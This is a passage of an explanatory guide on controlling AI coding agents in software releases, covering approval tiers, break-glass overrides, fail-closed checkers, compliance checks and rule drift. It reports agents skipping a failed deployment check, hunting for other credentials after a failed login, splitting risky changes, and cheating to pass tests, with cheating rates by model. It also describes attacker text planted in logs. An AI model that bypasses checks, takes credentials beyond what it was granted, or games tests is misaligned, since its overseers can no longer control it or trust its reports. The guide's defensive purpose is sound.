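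None of these products satisfies the example norm as it stands, because the norm requires approval from the release manager, not a model. The company can change the norm to let a model approve some changes, such as corrections to the help pages, but that decision belongs to whoever has authority over the norm. A repository administrator who switches on AI approvals may change the norm without noticing.

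### Sorting changes by risk

Approvers have limited attention, so it makes sense to save it for the changes that need it. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in change approval, because people then have less time for the risky ones. Forrester likewise criticises companies that put low-risk changes through a heavy process.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim as the least human review time that does not lead to more reversals or incidents. According to paddo, a classifier reads each change and sets how many people must approve it. Claudenews reports that a documentation change needs no human approval and a high-risk change needs approval from two people.

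OpenAI applies a similar principle to releasing its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. As when software moves from development to staging to production, a mistake can do more damage at each later stage, so the model must pass a gate before each move.

For the shop, the sorting could depend on how much damage a mistake would do and how easily the team could undo it:

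| Change | Who approves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | A model | The damage is trivial |
| Rearrange the product page | A colleague | Customers will notice a mistake, but the team can undo it in minutes |
| Change how the checkout calculates prices | A colleague and the release manager | A mistake costs money immediately |
| Delete a field from the customer database | The release manager and a database specialist | The team may be unable to undo it |

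The norm as written requires the release manager to approve all four, so the head of engineering has to agree to this table first. If five of the day's 60 releases then go to the release manager, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish within an hour.

The size of a change doesn't reliably indicate its risk. Moving a decimal point alters one character and can cut every price in a shop by 90%, while renaming a function may touch fifty files without affecting any customer.

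Sorting changes by file path is simple and repeatable. Smith suggests letting Copilot approve documentation while people keep control of anything that touches payments or logins. But a path rule would treat a new refund promise on a shop's help page as documentation. A text classifier could detect the promise, although it will sometimes be wrong. The shop can use both methods and choose the higher-risk category when they disagree.

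The agent that wrote a change should not choose its category or declare it an emergency. The agent could also split a risky change into several that look routine, so the classifier's input should include other recent changes to the same feature. To check the classification, the release manager can read a few randomly chosen changes each week that went out without her approval. If she would have refused any of them, the team should move changes of that kind into a higher category.

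## Exceptions, emergencies and wrongly blocked work

The release norm ends with "except in an emergency", and no team can list in advance every case those words should cover. Legal philosophers have debated this difficulty since 1958, mostly through the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### No vehicles in the park

In a lecture quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, the philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that a rule against vehicles plainly forbids cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by debatable cases.

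Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), that no rule could settle every case, even a longer one that named bicycles and roller skates. People cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but it has not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody thought of one. If the council defines every term rigidly anyway, it decides such cases "in the dark".

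Hart calls this feature of rules open texture. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) distinguishes it from vagueness. A rule that requires headlights after dark is vague about dusk, and its writers know that. Open texture means that even a precise word can become doubtful when something unexpected happens.

A rule can give the wrong result even when its wording is clear. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but few people would think a ban on vehicles in the park was meant to cover this one. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose.

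The release norm has all these problems. "Emergency" is vague, and "production release" becomes unclear when an agent turns on a dormant feature by changing a setting on the live system, without installing anything. If today's version is losing orders, restoring yesterday's is clearly a production release, but waiting for a new approval would delay what is probably the safest repair.

Hart still saw a use for rules. We may break a promise to visit a friend if someone else is dangerously ill, but we still have a rule about keeping promises. In his view, rules work best where one fact nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing, so the exceptions are few and easy to identify. A ban on deleting customer data fits this description, but the emergency exception doesn't, so the team also needs a way to judge emergencies as they come up.

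### Exceptions, waivers, emergency access and false blocks

When a rule stands in the way of something that ought to happen, the right response depends on what has gone wrong:

| | Who decides | Example at the shop | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exception | The rule's owner, in advance | Going back to the last approved version needs no new approval | Nothing |
| Waiver | An authorised person, before the action and for one case | The head of engineering lifts the freeze for one version until midnight | The waiver expires |
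| Emergency access, or "break-glass" | Someone whom the company has authorised in advance, on the spot | The on-call engineer releases a repair without approval | Others review what she did |
| False block | Nobody, because the check is mistaken | A hook refuses a release to a test server called "product-test" because the name contains "prod" | The team corrects the check |

A waiver sets a rule aside once, in a case where the rule applies. A false block occurs when a check stops an action that the norm never forbade. If a team keeps granting waivers for false blocks, it gets its work done, but the faulty check stays in place.

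Break-glass is named after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes such an override for a service that blocks unapproved software. The audit log automatically records each use, even if the software would have passed the check, so later review doesn't rely on anyone remembering to report it. At the UK's Ministry of Justice, the engineers who administer shared tools treat breaking the glass as a last resort. The ministry's *Break Glass Process* encourages teams to agree with these engineers before an emergency on who may request it.

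### A security flaw on a Friday night

The shop allows no releases from Friday noon to Monday morning. At 11 p.m. on Friday, an agent reading the server logs finds that someone is using a flaw in the checkout page to copy customers' addresses at about 300 an hour. The agent writes a fix, which passes its tests. The release manager is asleep and does not answer her phone.

The table assumes that the deputy would take 15 minutes to decide, the head of engineering 30, and the on-call engineer five.

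| Response | Addresses lost | What it depends on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block until the release manager wakes at 7 a.m. | 2,400 | Nothing | The theft continues all night |
| Ask a deputy | 75 | A deputy who is awake and has authority over both the approval and the freeze | She may know less about the checkout |
| Get a time-limited waiver of the freeze | 150 | The head of engineering, and someone to approve the release | A broad waiver lets other changes out too |
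| Use emergency access | 25 | An on-call engineer with the right credentials | A hurried repair breaks the checkout |

Blocking is the worst choice here because someone is exploiting the flaw, though it would be reasonable otherwise. Emergency access is the fastest option, but it leaves one tired person to judge the repair alone. The shop should probably call the deputy first and let the on-call engineer use emergency access if the deputy has not answered within 15 minutes. If the deputy can approve releases but not lift the freeze, she also needs a waiver from the head of engineering. The waiver should name the exact version and expire after an hour or two, so that nobody can use it for an unrelated change on Saturday.

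The on-call engineer can also take the checkout page offline while she waits. This costs some overnight sales, but it stops the theft without releasing new code, and she can undo it in minutes.

### Who may declare an emergency

The shop should keep a short list of people who may declare an emergency, such as the release manager, her deputies and whoever is on call. The agent should wake one of them and present the log entries, the affected page, the proposed repair and the test results.

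The agent should not declare an emergency itself, because it would then be deciding whether its own work can skip approval. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. An agent like that could treat any obstacle as an emergency.

Even a careful agent can be deceived. Server logs often record text that visitors type, so an attacker could plant false signs of a break-in there, along with a suggested "repair" that gives him access to the system. A person can be fooled too, but she can phone a colleague or notice that the evidence is inconsistent.

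A person can also be held accountable for the decision. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* lists this as one benefit of a formal override in its policy engine, Sentinel, because the person who overrides a failed check cannot later deny having done so.

The emergency credentials must be stored where the agent cannot reach them. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent whose login failed searched settings and configuration files for other credentials. If the override is a field in the release request, an agent that can write the request can also fill in the field.

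The best argument for letting the agent declare emergencies is speed, since 75 customer addresses leak during the 15 minutes it waits for a deputy. But the shop can get most of that speed by letting the agent take the checkout page offline. If the agent does this by mistake, the shop loses a few orders, whereas a bad release could expose every customer.

### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents run overnight or inside an automated pipeline, where nobody is available to answer when the decision is to "ask". The safe default, as with Anthropic's release gate, is to treat "ask" as a refusal, and the agent then needs something useful to do.

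When Claude Code's Auto Mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and calls in the user, or ends the run if it is unattended.

Ending the run stops an agent that keeps retrying an action a rule blocks, but it could also keep people from learning about an important discovery. Suppose the Friday agent tried to release its repair three times, was refused each time, and shut down without telling anyone about the theft. To prevent this, the team should let agents alert the on-call engineer without approval, and have them do so before attempting a repair. Less urgent questions can wait in a queue until morning, with the finished work saved beside them.

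### When the checker itself fails

A checker can crash, lose its network connection or take too long to respond. A system that then refuses every action fails closed, and one that lets every action through fails open.

Operators of Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs applications across a cluster of computers, have long faced this choice. Requests to change the cluster go to a control server, which can consult an outside checker, called an admission webhook, before accepting them. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, the control server rejects a request by default if the checker fails. Gatekeeper, a checker built on Open Policy Agent, is set up to let the request through by default. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains that Gatekeeper relies on later audits to find whatever got in while it was down.

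Failing closed can stop far more than the actions that the rules concern. Egan, in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, describes an incident at Jetstack, a company that builds Kubernetes platforms for its customers. It happened on a cluster that many teams used to test their applications:

1. Jetstack began a routine upgrade of the cluster's control servers. The same upgrade had worked on another cluster earlier that day.
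2. While starting up, one control server tried to update a configuration record. The Open Policy Agent checker had to answer first, but it did not respond, and the update timed out.
3. The server could not pass its health check without the update, so it kept crashing and restarting.
4. The cluster's other computers could no longer reliably report that they were healthy. An automatic repair feature took them for broken and rebuilt them in an endless loop, and every team lost service.

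The engineers ended the outage by deleting the checker's registration. The policy applied to only two kinds of resource, but the checker had been receiving requests about everything, including the cluster's own housekeeping. Jetstack then limited the checker to those two kinds and set it to restart automatically when it stops responding.

A checker can also prevent its own recovery. If every computer in a cluster disappears, Gatekeeper disappears too, and the cluster may be unable to add a new computer without Gatekeeper's approval. Kubernetes never sends requests to change a checker's registration through the checkers, so an administrator can always remove one. *We all fall down* retells a friend's account of such a deadlock at an unnamed streaming company. The only copy of the policy checker was evicted to make room for another program, and for five days nothing new could start, including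 the checker itself. Open Policy Agent warns about the same mechanism.

Failing open avoids all this, but anyone who can crash the checker can then get past it. An agent might crash it by accident, for example by sending more requests than it can handle. Guidance from Kubernetes (2022) suggests a compromise in which critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

The shop's release gate should fail closed, because most releases can wait an hour and a bad one may do lasting harm. Its check on file names can fail open, since a later scan will find the bad names. The emergency route must not depend on the checker. In Sentinel, for example, a policy that returns a failure may allow an override, but HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that nobody can override a policy that crashes, as it might because of a typing error. If that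 happened on Friday night, the on-call engineer would have to fix the policy before she could release a fix for the shop.

The log should also distinguish a checker's failure from its approval, so that a reviewer can find every release that went through unchecked. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists separate messages for a blocked deployment, a break-glass release, a release that went through because the checker was unavailable, and a violation that the system recorded but did not block.

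### What Google learned about false alarms

A working checker can still block the wrong things. Software companies learned early how much of this people will tolerate from static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it.

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's platform for program analysis tools. A warning counts as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it, even if the warning is technically correct. Google requires that fewer than 10% of the warnings shown in code review be effective false positives. For checks that stop the software from building, the limit is essentially zero.

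*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a company-wide effort in 2009 to deal with warnings from the FindBugs tool. Engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not worth the time to fix, so Google had reason to care about more than technical accuracy.

Tricorder therefore lets developers click "Not useful" on a warning. The Tricorder team compares these clicks with requests for a fix, and if an analyser's "Not useful" rate rises above 10%, the team switches it off until its authors improve it. Some complaints are caused by a warning's wording. Developers complained about one check about once a week because they thought it was wrong. It was right every time, and the complaints stopped when its authors rewrote the message.

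Google's measure counts an ignored warning against the tool, since developers ignore warnings they think are silly. It works less well for agents, because an agent may rewrite harmless code to satisfy a warning, which would look like a success. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the warnings and refusals that agents receive and judge whether each one was correct.

### Ten good actions for every bad one

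Google's limit is a share of warnings, which can be high even when a check wrongly blocks very few good actions. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is bad, and a check catches every bad action but also blocks 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

```
bad actions blocked:   100
good actions blocked:  1% of 99,900 = 999
correct blocks:        100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9%
```

The check stops about ten good actions for each bad one, because good actions are far more common. For only 10% of its blocks to be wrong, it could stop only about 11 of the 99,900 good actions, or one in 9,000.

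*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same calculation for software that looks for break-ins. It assumes a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if the software recognises all 20 and raises a false alarm for only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are false. Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore a detector with many false alarms.

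One remedy is to apply the check only where bad actions are more common. If one in 50 commands that touch production is bad, the same check blocks 20 bad commands and about ten good ones in every 1,000, so two thirds of its blocks are correct.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to review flagged actions a second time. Auto Mode first runs a quick filter, which on its own wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower review of the flagged actions then clears most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the filter had rightly caught. With both steps, Auto Mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones.

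Whether ten false blocks are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Anthropic reports that a false block in Auto Mode usually makes the agent retry once, so ten of them are worth accepting to prevent one deleted database. But if a check delays ten repairs to a checkout system, the delays could easily do more harm than the bad release it prevents.

### Warnings, overrides and trial runs

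A team does not have to choose between blocking and doing nothing. Sentinel offers three enforcement levels:

- **Advisory.** The action goes ahead, and the user or the log gets a warning.
- **Soft mandatory.** The action stops unless an authorised person overrides the policy. In HashiCorp's Terraform Enterprise, the organisation's owner can add a comment explaining why.
- **Hard mandatory.** Nobody can override the policy. The only way past it is to change the action or the policy itself.

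The level is set outside the policy's text, so the shop could apply one policy on untested code as advisory in development and soft mandatory in production. Soft mandatory fits the release freeze, which sometimes needs a waiver. Hard mandatory fits a ban on agents deleting the customer database, since that deletion would probably never be urgent.

New rules should start in report-only mode, where the engine records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes two such modes in Gatekeeper. "Dryrun" only records violations, while "warn" also shows them to whoever made the request. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends using one of them for new rules and during migrations, before switching to "deny". With agents, "dryrun" probably gives the cleaner test, because an agent that reads a warning may change what it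 does next.

A trial run is much better at revealing false blocks than missed violations. At 60 releases a day, two weeks produce 840 releases. If the rule would block 1% of the good ones, the team will have about eight false blocks to study. But if one release in 1,000 is bad, the team can expect only about one bad release, and there is a 43% chance of none. That is too few to show how reliably the rule catches bad releases, so the team also has to test it on invented violations.

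### Strict rules or the agent's judgement

Testing won't eliminate every false block, because no one can word a rule so that it settles every future case, a problem known as open texture. A team could tell the agent the purpose of each rule and let it decide when to make an exception, or it could enforce the rule as written and send the hard cases to a person.

Schauer gives the best argument for strictness, which is that people accept a rule's occasional bad results because they don't want judges or police officers to change the rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. A park keeper who may admit any vehicle that serves the park's purpose will get some cases wrong, and drivers will learn which stories persuade him. An agent has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a story that works once may work in every session. Strictness is the better choice when a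 mistake would be hard to undo, when the agent may be reading text from attackers, and when a person can answer in time.

Fuller's truck illustrates the case for judgement, because a rule applied without regard to its purpose gives silly results in cases its writers missed. An agent that works all night will meet many such cases. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Auto Mode's classifier that saw the agent's commands but not the user's messages missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Knowing what people want therefore reduces false blocks, but it also makes the classifier somewhat less safe. Judgement is the better choice when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, when cases vary too much for a rule, and when waiting for a person would do more harm than an occasional error. Renaming files and reorganising a test folder meet these conditions, but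 releasing software to customers usually does not.

A separate classifier can judge whether an agent may take an action. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

A team can also let the agent use a rule's purpose to justify extra caution, but not to justify breaking the rule. An agent that knows the holiday freeze is about thin staffing can hold back a risky release at other times when half the team is away, and ask first. If the office is full on 27 December, the agent still can't release without a waiver, but it can use the full office as an argument when it asks the deputy for one. The deputy will have to answer some unnecessary questions under this approach.

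## What a passed compliance check proves

Months after a release, an outside auditor may ask an organization to show that it followed its own norm. She has to work from records, and more and more of these come from automated checks. Before relying on a passed check, she needs to know how it connects to the obligation she is auditing.

### From a law to a piece of evidence

Suppose the company that owns the shop is listed on a US stock exchange. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires its management to report each year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. A control is a measure an organisation adopts to meet a requirement. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine these controls. The Act contains no rules about software releases, but a faulty or dishonest change to the checkout could make the accounts wrong, because the checkout calculates the prices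 behind the company's revenue.

Here is the chain for version 4f2c9e1, a change to the price calculation that an agent wrote:

| Link | At the shop | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Management reports on its controls over financial reporting | The law |
| Control | Somebody other than the author approves every tested change to the checkout before release | Management, with advice from the auditor |
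| Test | For each release, compare the version, author, approver and test run with the ticket | A platform engineer |
| Result | "4f2c9e1: pass" | Software |
| Evidence | The ticket, the test record, the deployment log and the code of the check | Several systems, none of which the agent can edit |

The requirement can also come from a contract. A bank might buy only from suppliers with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how a service company protects its customers' data and systems. The criteria for these reports include authorising, testing and approving changes, so the shop could use the same control and test for both requirements.

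The record also has to name the engineer who started the agent's session, so the check can detect whether she approved her own agent's work.

A program can check every release for approval, whereas auditors have traditionally tested a sample. A shop that makes 60 releases a day makes 21,900 a year. If one in 1,000 skips the approval, that is about 22 releases, and a random sample of 25 has only a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

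### Tests that run every day

Compliance-as-code means writing the tests of a control as code and running them repeatedly. A policy engine typically decides on an action before it happens, whereas a compliance test inspects the state of a system afterwards. In Chef InSpec, a widely used tool for this, a test of the shop's release gate could look like this:

```ruby
control "release-rules-01" do
  title "Agents cannot edit the release rules"
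  describe file("/etc/shop/release-rules.rego") do
    it { should exist }
    it { should_not be_writable.by_user("agent") }
  end
end
```

The `describe` line selects a file on the server, and each `it` line states something that must be true of it. The line about existence is needed because a missing file isn't writable either, so without that line the test would still pass after someone deleted the rules.

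Test results are easier to use if every tool records them in the same format. NIST's OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) is a set of machine-readable formats for lists of controls, descriptions of how a system implements them, and assessment results. A program can check that an OSCAL file has all the required fields, but a file can pass this check even if the statements in those fields are false.

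### The FedRAMP experience

The US government is trying this approach on a large scale. FedRAMP, its programme for vetting cloud services before agencies use them, long relied on written descriptions of a provider's security. Its newer path, FedRAMP 20x, began in 2025 and uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of outcomes that a provider has to demonstrate. Four of FedRAMP's indicators concern change management:

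- The provider logs and monitors changes.
- Where reasonable, it changes systems by redeploying version-controlled files and does not edit them directly.
- It automates the testing of changes throughout deployment.
- It keeps reviewing whether its change procedures work.

FedRAMP (2026) released the full rules on 24 June 2026. On 2 November it announced that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full certification in Class C, the class closest to the old "moderate" level. By then there were also seven entry-level certifications and about two dozen from the pilots, and nearly 100 products had begun the process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). The older path closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

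The pilots suggest that automation speeds up the production of evidence more than its review. Providers submitted 26 complete packages to the first pilot in under three months, but FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff finished reviewing only 13 because they had not expected so many. In its recap of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) lists practices that significantly shortened reviews, without giving times. These include using machine-readable files with a consistent structure, setting clear criteria for when a check fails, and having the assessor review the checks' code. Reassigning staff can also shorten reviews. On the older path, FedRAMP (2025) cut the final review to under 30 days after moving nearly all its staff to the backlog.

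Much of the assessors' work still takes judgement. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes verification from validation. For a firewall, verification establishes that the provider has set up the rules it described, and validation establishes that those rules block traffic. The InSpec test above is only verification. It confirms that agents can't edit the file, but the policy engine might be loading its rules from somewhere else.

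For both questions, assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots. In its guidance, FedRAMP also tells them to ask the provider's engineers about design choices and failure modes, then test the answers. Assessors in the second pilot valued working closely with providers but were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

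Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), a provider may leave a rule unimplemented if it explains the risk to customers and a senior official accepts the reason. The provider may also decide that a particular measure needs no automation. A program can confirm that the official signed, but not whether the risk was worth taking.

### What projects use these tools for

FedRAMP's providers have a strong incentive to automate their evidence. To find out what other developers do, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, examined 399 GitHub repositories that use at least one of nine policy tools:

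| Tool | What its rules govern | Share of repositories | Share of policy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | Anything | 29% | 62% |
| Kyverno | Kubernetes | 21% | 16% |
| Pulumi | Infrastructure-as-code | 20% | 4% |
| Cloud Custodian | Cloud resources | 16% | 3% |
| Gatekeeper | Kubernetes | 16% | 7% |
| AWS Config | Amazon's cloud | 6% | 3% |
| Sentinel | HashiCorp's products | 5% | 4% |
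| Cedar | Permissions in applications | 4% | 1% |
| Kubewarden | Kubernetes | 1% | Under 1% |

About 85% of the repositories use only one of these tools. The most common pair is Open Policy Agent and Gatekeeper, which is unsurprising because Gatekeeper is built on Open Policy Agent. The paper reports 30% for this pair, but that cannot be a share of all repositories, since fewer than 15% use more than one tool.

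The researchers had a language model label 373 sampled policy files by purpose, then reviewed its labels. Security accounted for 65.4% and compliance for 21.3%. The remaining 13% or so covered cost, automated workflows and deployment, which is where a rule about release approval would belong. Teams may enforce approvals through their code-hosting platform instead, so this doesn't show that they leave approvals unchecked.

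The compliance label also covers rules that a resource must have a certain tag or follow a naming convention, so a project can pass all its compliance checks without testing any legal requirement.

We can learn little from the sample about companies that run agents. Tutorials, demonstrations and other documentation make up 37% of the repositories, and the researchers selected projects by their activity in 2024.

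### From a pass to a met requirement

Back at the shop, the check has returned "pass" for version 4f2c9e1 and every other release this year. To conclude from this that the control worked all year, the company has to establish four more things:

1. The rule matches the requirement.
2. The check covers every route to production.
3. The facts that the check reads are true.
4. The log is complete.

A rule can easily test something that is only close to the requirement. The control requires approval before release, but a check that only looks for an approved ticket also passes if the release manager approved it the next morning. FedRAMP's indicators leave room for a similar mistake. All four on change management refer to CM-3, the NIST control that includes approving or rejecting each proposed change, but none mentions approval, so a provider that automated only their wording could miss that requirement.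 The remedy is to note beside each rule which requirement it serves, and to run the rule on invented cases that should fail, such as a release with a late approval.

Even a well-matched rule fails if changes can bypass it. An agent with access to the live database could alter a price without releasing any software, and every release that day would still pass. To catch this, the company can compare the running code and current prices with what the approved changes should have produced. Someone then investigates any difference that no ticket explains. This is easier if the team never edits live systems directly, because any direct edit then stands out.

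The facts a check relies on can also be wrong. If the agent writes its own test report, the check confirms only that the agent reported a pass. As with the tickets behind the release gate, the check needs a record the agent cannot edit, here from the system that ran the tests. A second source also helps. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for each indicator, but they add little if they share a source, because two scripts that read the same false ticket will both pass.

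An incomplete log is the hardest failure to notice. If the logging service stops for two hours, a search for unapproved releases during those hours finds none, just as it would if every release had been approved. The deployment server can number its releases consecutively so that a missing record leaves a gap, and the check can fail whenever it finds no release records. Once a week, the team can also try to release a harmless test program without approval, to confirm that the gate refuses it and that the refusal appears in the log.

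Small doubts add up. If the company is 95% sure of each of the four points, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of all of them:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81
```

The figure also falls over time unless someone keeps the checks up to date with the system.

### When the agent aims at the check

Most checks are proxies for something harder to measure, and a proxy becomes less reliable once someone tries to satisfy it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

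People also game checks, for example by tidying their paperwork just before an audit. But an agent can make hundreds of attempts in an hour and learn more about what the check accepts from each refusal. Developers also train models by rewarding results that automated graders accept, which can teach a model to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and can properly solve 900 of them. If it never cheats, 900 pass and 100 fail. If it cheats to pass the check on half of the tasks it can't solve, 950 pass, and about 5% of those passes are worthless. A manager who watches only the pass rate will think the agent has improved from 90% to 95%.

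How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows seven of the models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

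| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and models from a single developer range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The same passed check is therefore much better evidence with some models than with others. A company that switches models may weaken its controls even if its rules stay the same, so it should retest the controls after a switch.

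These rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat at the shop, where the tasks and the opportunities to cheat are different. An average rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could also mean that the agent cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. If that scenario resembles the company's main use of the agent, the agent could cheat there far more often than the average suggests.

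Models also cheat on the tests that people use to choose a model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its environment.

A company can make its checks harder to game by hiding some of them from the agent. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But hiding checks conflicts with the advice to explain refusals, and explanations made agents far more likely to comply in the ActPlane experiments. A sensible compromise is to explain the checks that an agent can pass only by doing what the team wants, such as running a security scan, and to hide a separate set that tests the result. For the price calculation, the hidden tests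 could use a few hundred past orders whose correct totals the agent has never seen.

Teams tend to investigate failures, so they can miss a change that passes the check but defeats its purpose. The release manager's weekly random sample can catch some of these changes. Complaints and refunds in the week after a release can reveal others, because the agent can't reduce them by writing a better test report.

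### Who is accountable

If agents write and approve a price change and a program checks the approval, no person has decided on the change, but the law still holds people responsible. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify the company's financial reports, and they cannot delegate this to software. FedRAMP's certification rules likewise make the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything it submits, "especially" when an assessor, an adviser or an external tool supplied the information. Providers must also apply in their own name. FedRAMP used to accept applications from assessors on a provider's behalf, but this caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

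In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed adapting its security controls to AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public input on how to secure agents. Companies can already apply the existing controls, because CM-3 covers changes to a system whether a person or an agent wrote them.

The chief financial officer's signature achieves little if nobody below her could have noticed the problem. She will never read the price calculation, so she depends on people who can. The shop could make the release manager responsible for the approval control and a platform engineer for the program that tests it. Both need time to read the weekly sample and the authority to stop releases when something looks wrong. If the release manager has neither, holding her accountable only gives the company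 someone to blame.

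## Drift between written rules and practice

A rule and its check can both be right on the day someone writes them and wrong a year later, even if nobody edits either. Drift is a growing difference between what the rules say and what people and agents do, or what the system has become. It comes in three kinds, which need different repairs:

| What happens | Example at the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
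| People stop following a sound rule | Engineers declare an emergency whenever the release manager is slow to answer | Return to the rule |
| Practice improves and leaves the rule behind | Engineers release to 1% of customers first and watch for errors, which the rule doesn't mention | Rewrite the rule |
| The system changes, and the rule describes something that is gone | The checkout tests have moved, but the rule still names their old folder | Correct the facts in the rule |

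Each of these can happen without a failed check. The emergencies all have valid declarations, the cautious releases satisfy the written rule, and a command that finds no tests can still appear to succeed.

### Sound rules that people stop following

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalization of deviance" from studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber O-ring seals in its booster rocket joints failed. A presidential commission found that NASA had been flying with O-ring damage for years, and concluded that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

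In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she chose the *Challenger* accident as an example of misconduct. But when she examined the three most controversial violations, she found that NASA's staff had followed the agency's rules. When a flight damaged the O-rings, engineers treated this as a sign of danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The next shuttle came back safely, so the judgement became a precedent, and over time they accepted more and more damage.

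In 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a status for serious safety issues. The project manager then waived it before every flight up to Challenger, without fixing the O-rings. The commission that investigated the disaster took "waive" to mean "ignore", but each waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. On the eve of the launch, engineers who objected to launching in the cold did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

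The shop's emergency exception could go the same way. In February, the checkout page goes down while the release manager is on a flight, and the on-call engineer rightly declares an emergency. In April, someone declares one for a slow page, and in June for a feature promised to a customer by Friday. Each declaration is logged with a name and a reason, and nothing breaks. By autumn, engineers declare an emergency when the release manager simply hasn't replied yet, even though every declaration has satisfied the rule as the policy engine applies it.

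Summaries can hide drift between written rules and practice from senior staff. At NASA, day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. A monthly report of "14 emergency releases, no incidents" would similarly reassure senior staff while hiding the drift.

Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, called a related process "practical drift". Princeton University Press's page for his book *Friendly Fire* describes it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook studied a 1994 accident in which two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. His explanation, as summarised in *The social process of escalation*, is that each group had adapted its work in ways that made sense locally, and that these adaptations failed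 when the groups suddenly depended on each other.

Suppose the shop's checkout team accepts approvals in chat, while the warehouse team assumes that every release has a ticket. This causes no problems for months. Then one night a checkout release stops orders from reaching the warehouse, and the warehouse engineer finds no ticket recording the change.

### Practice that is better than the rule

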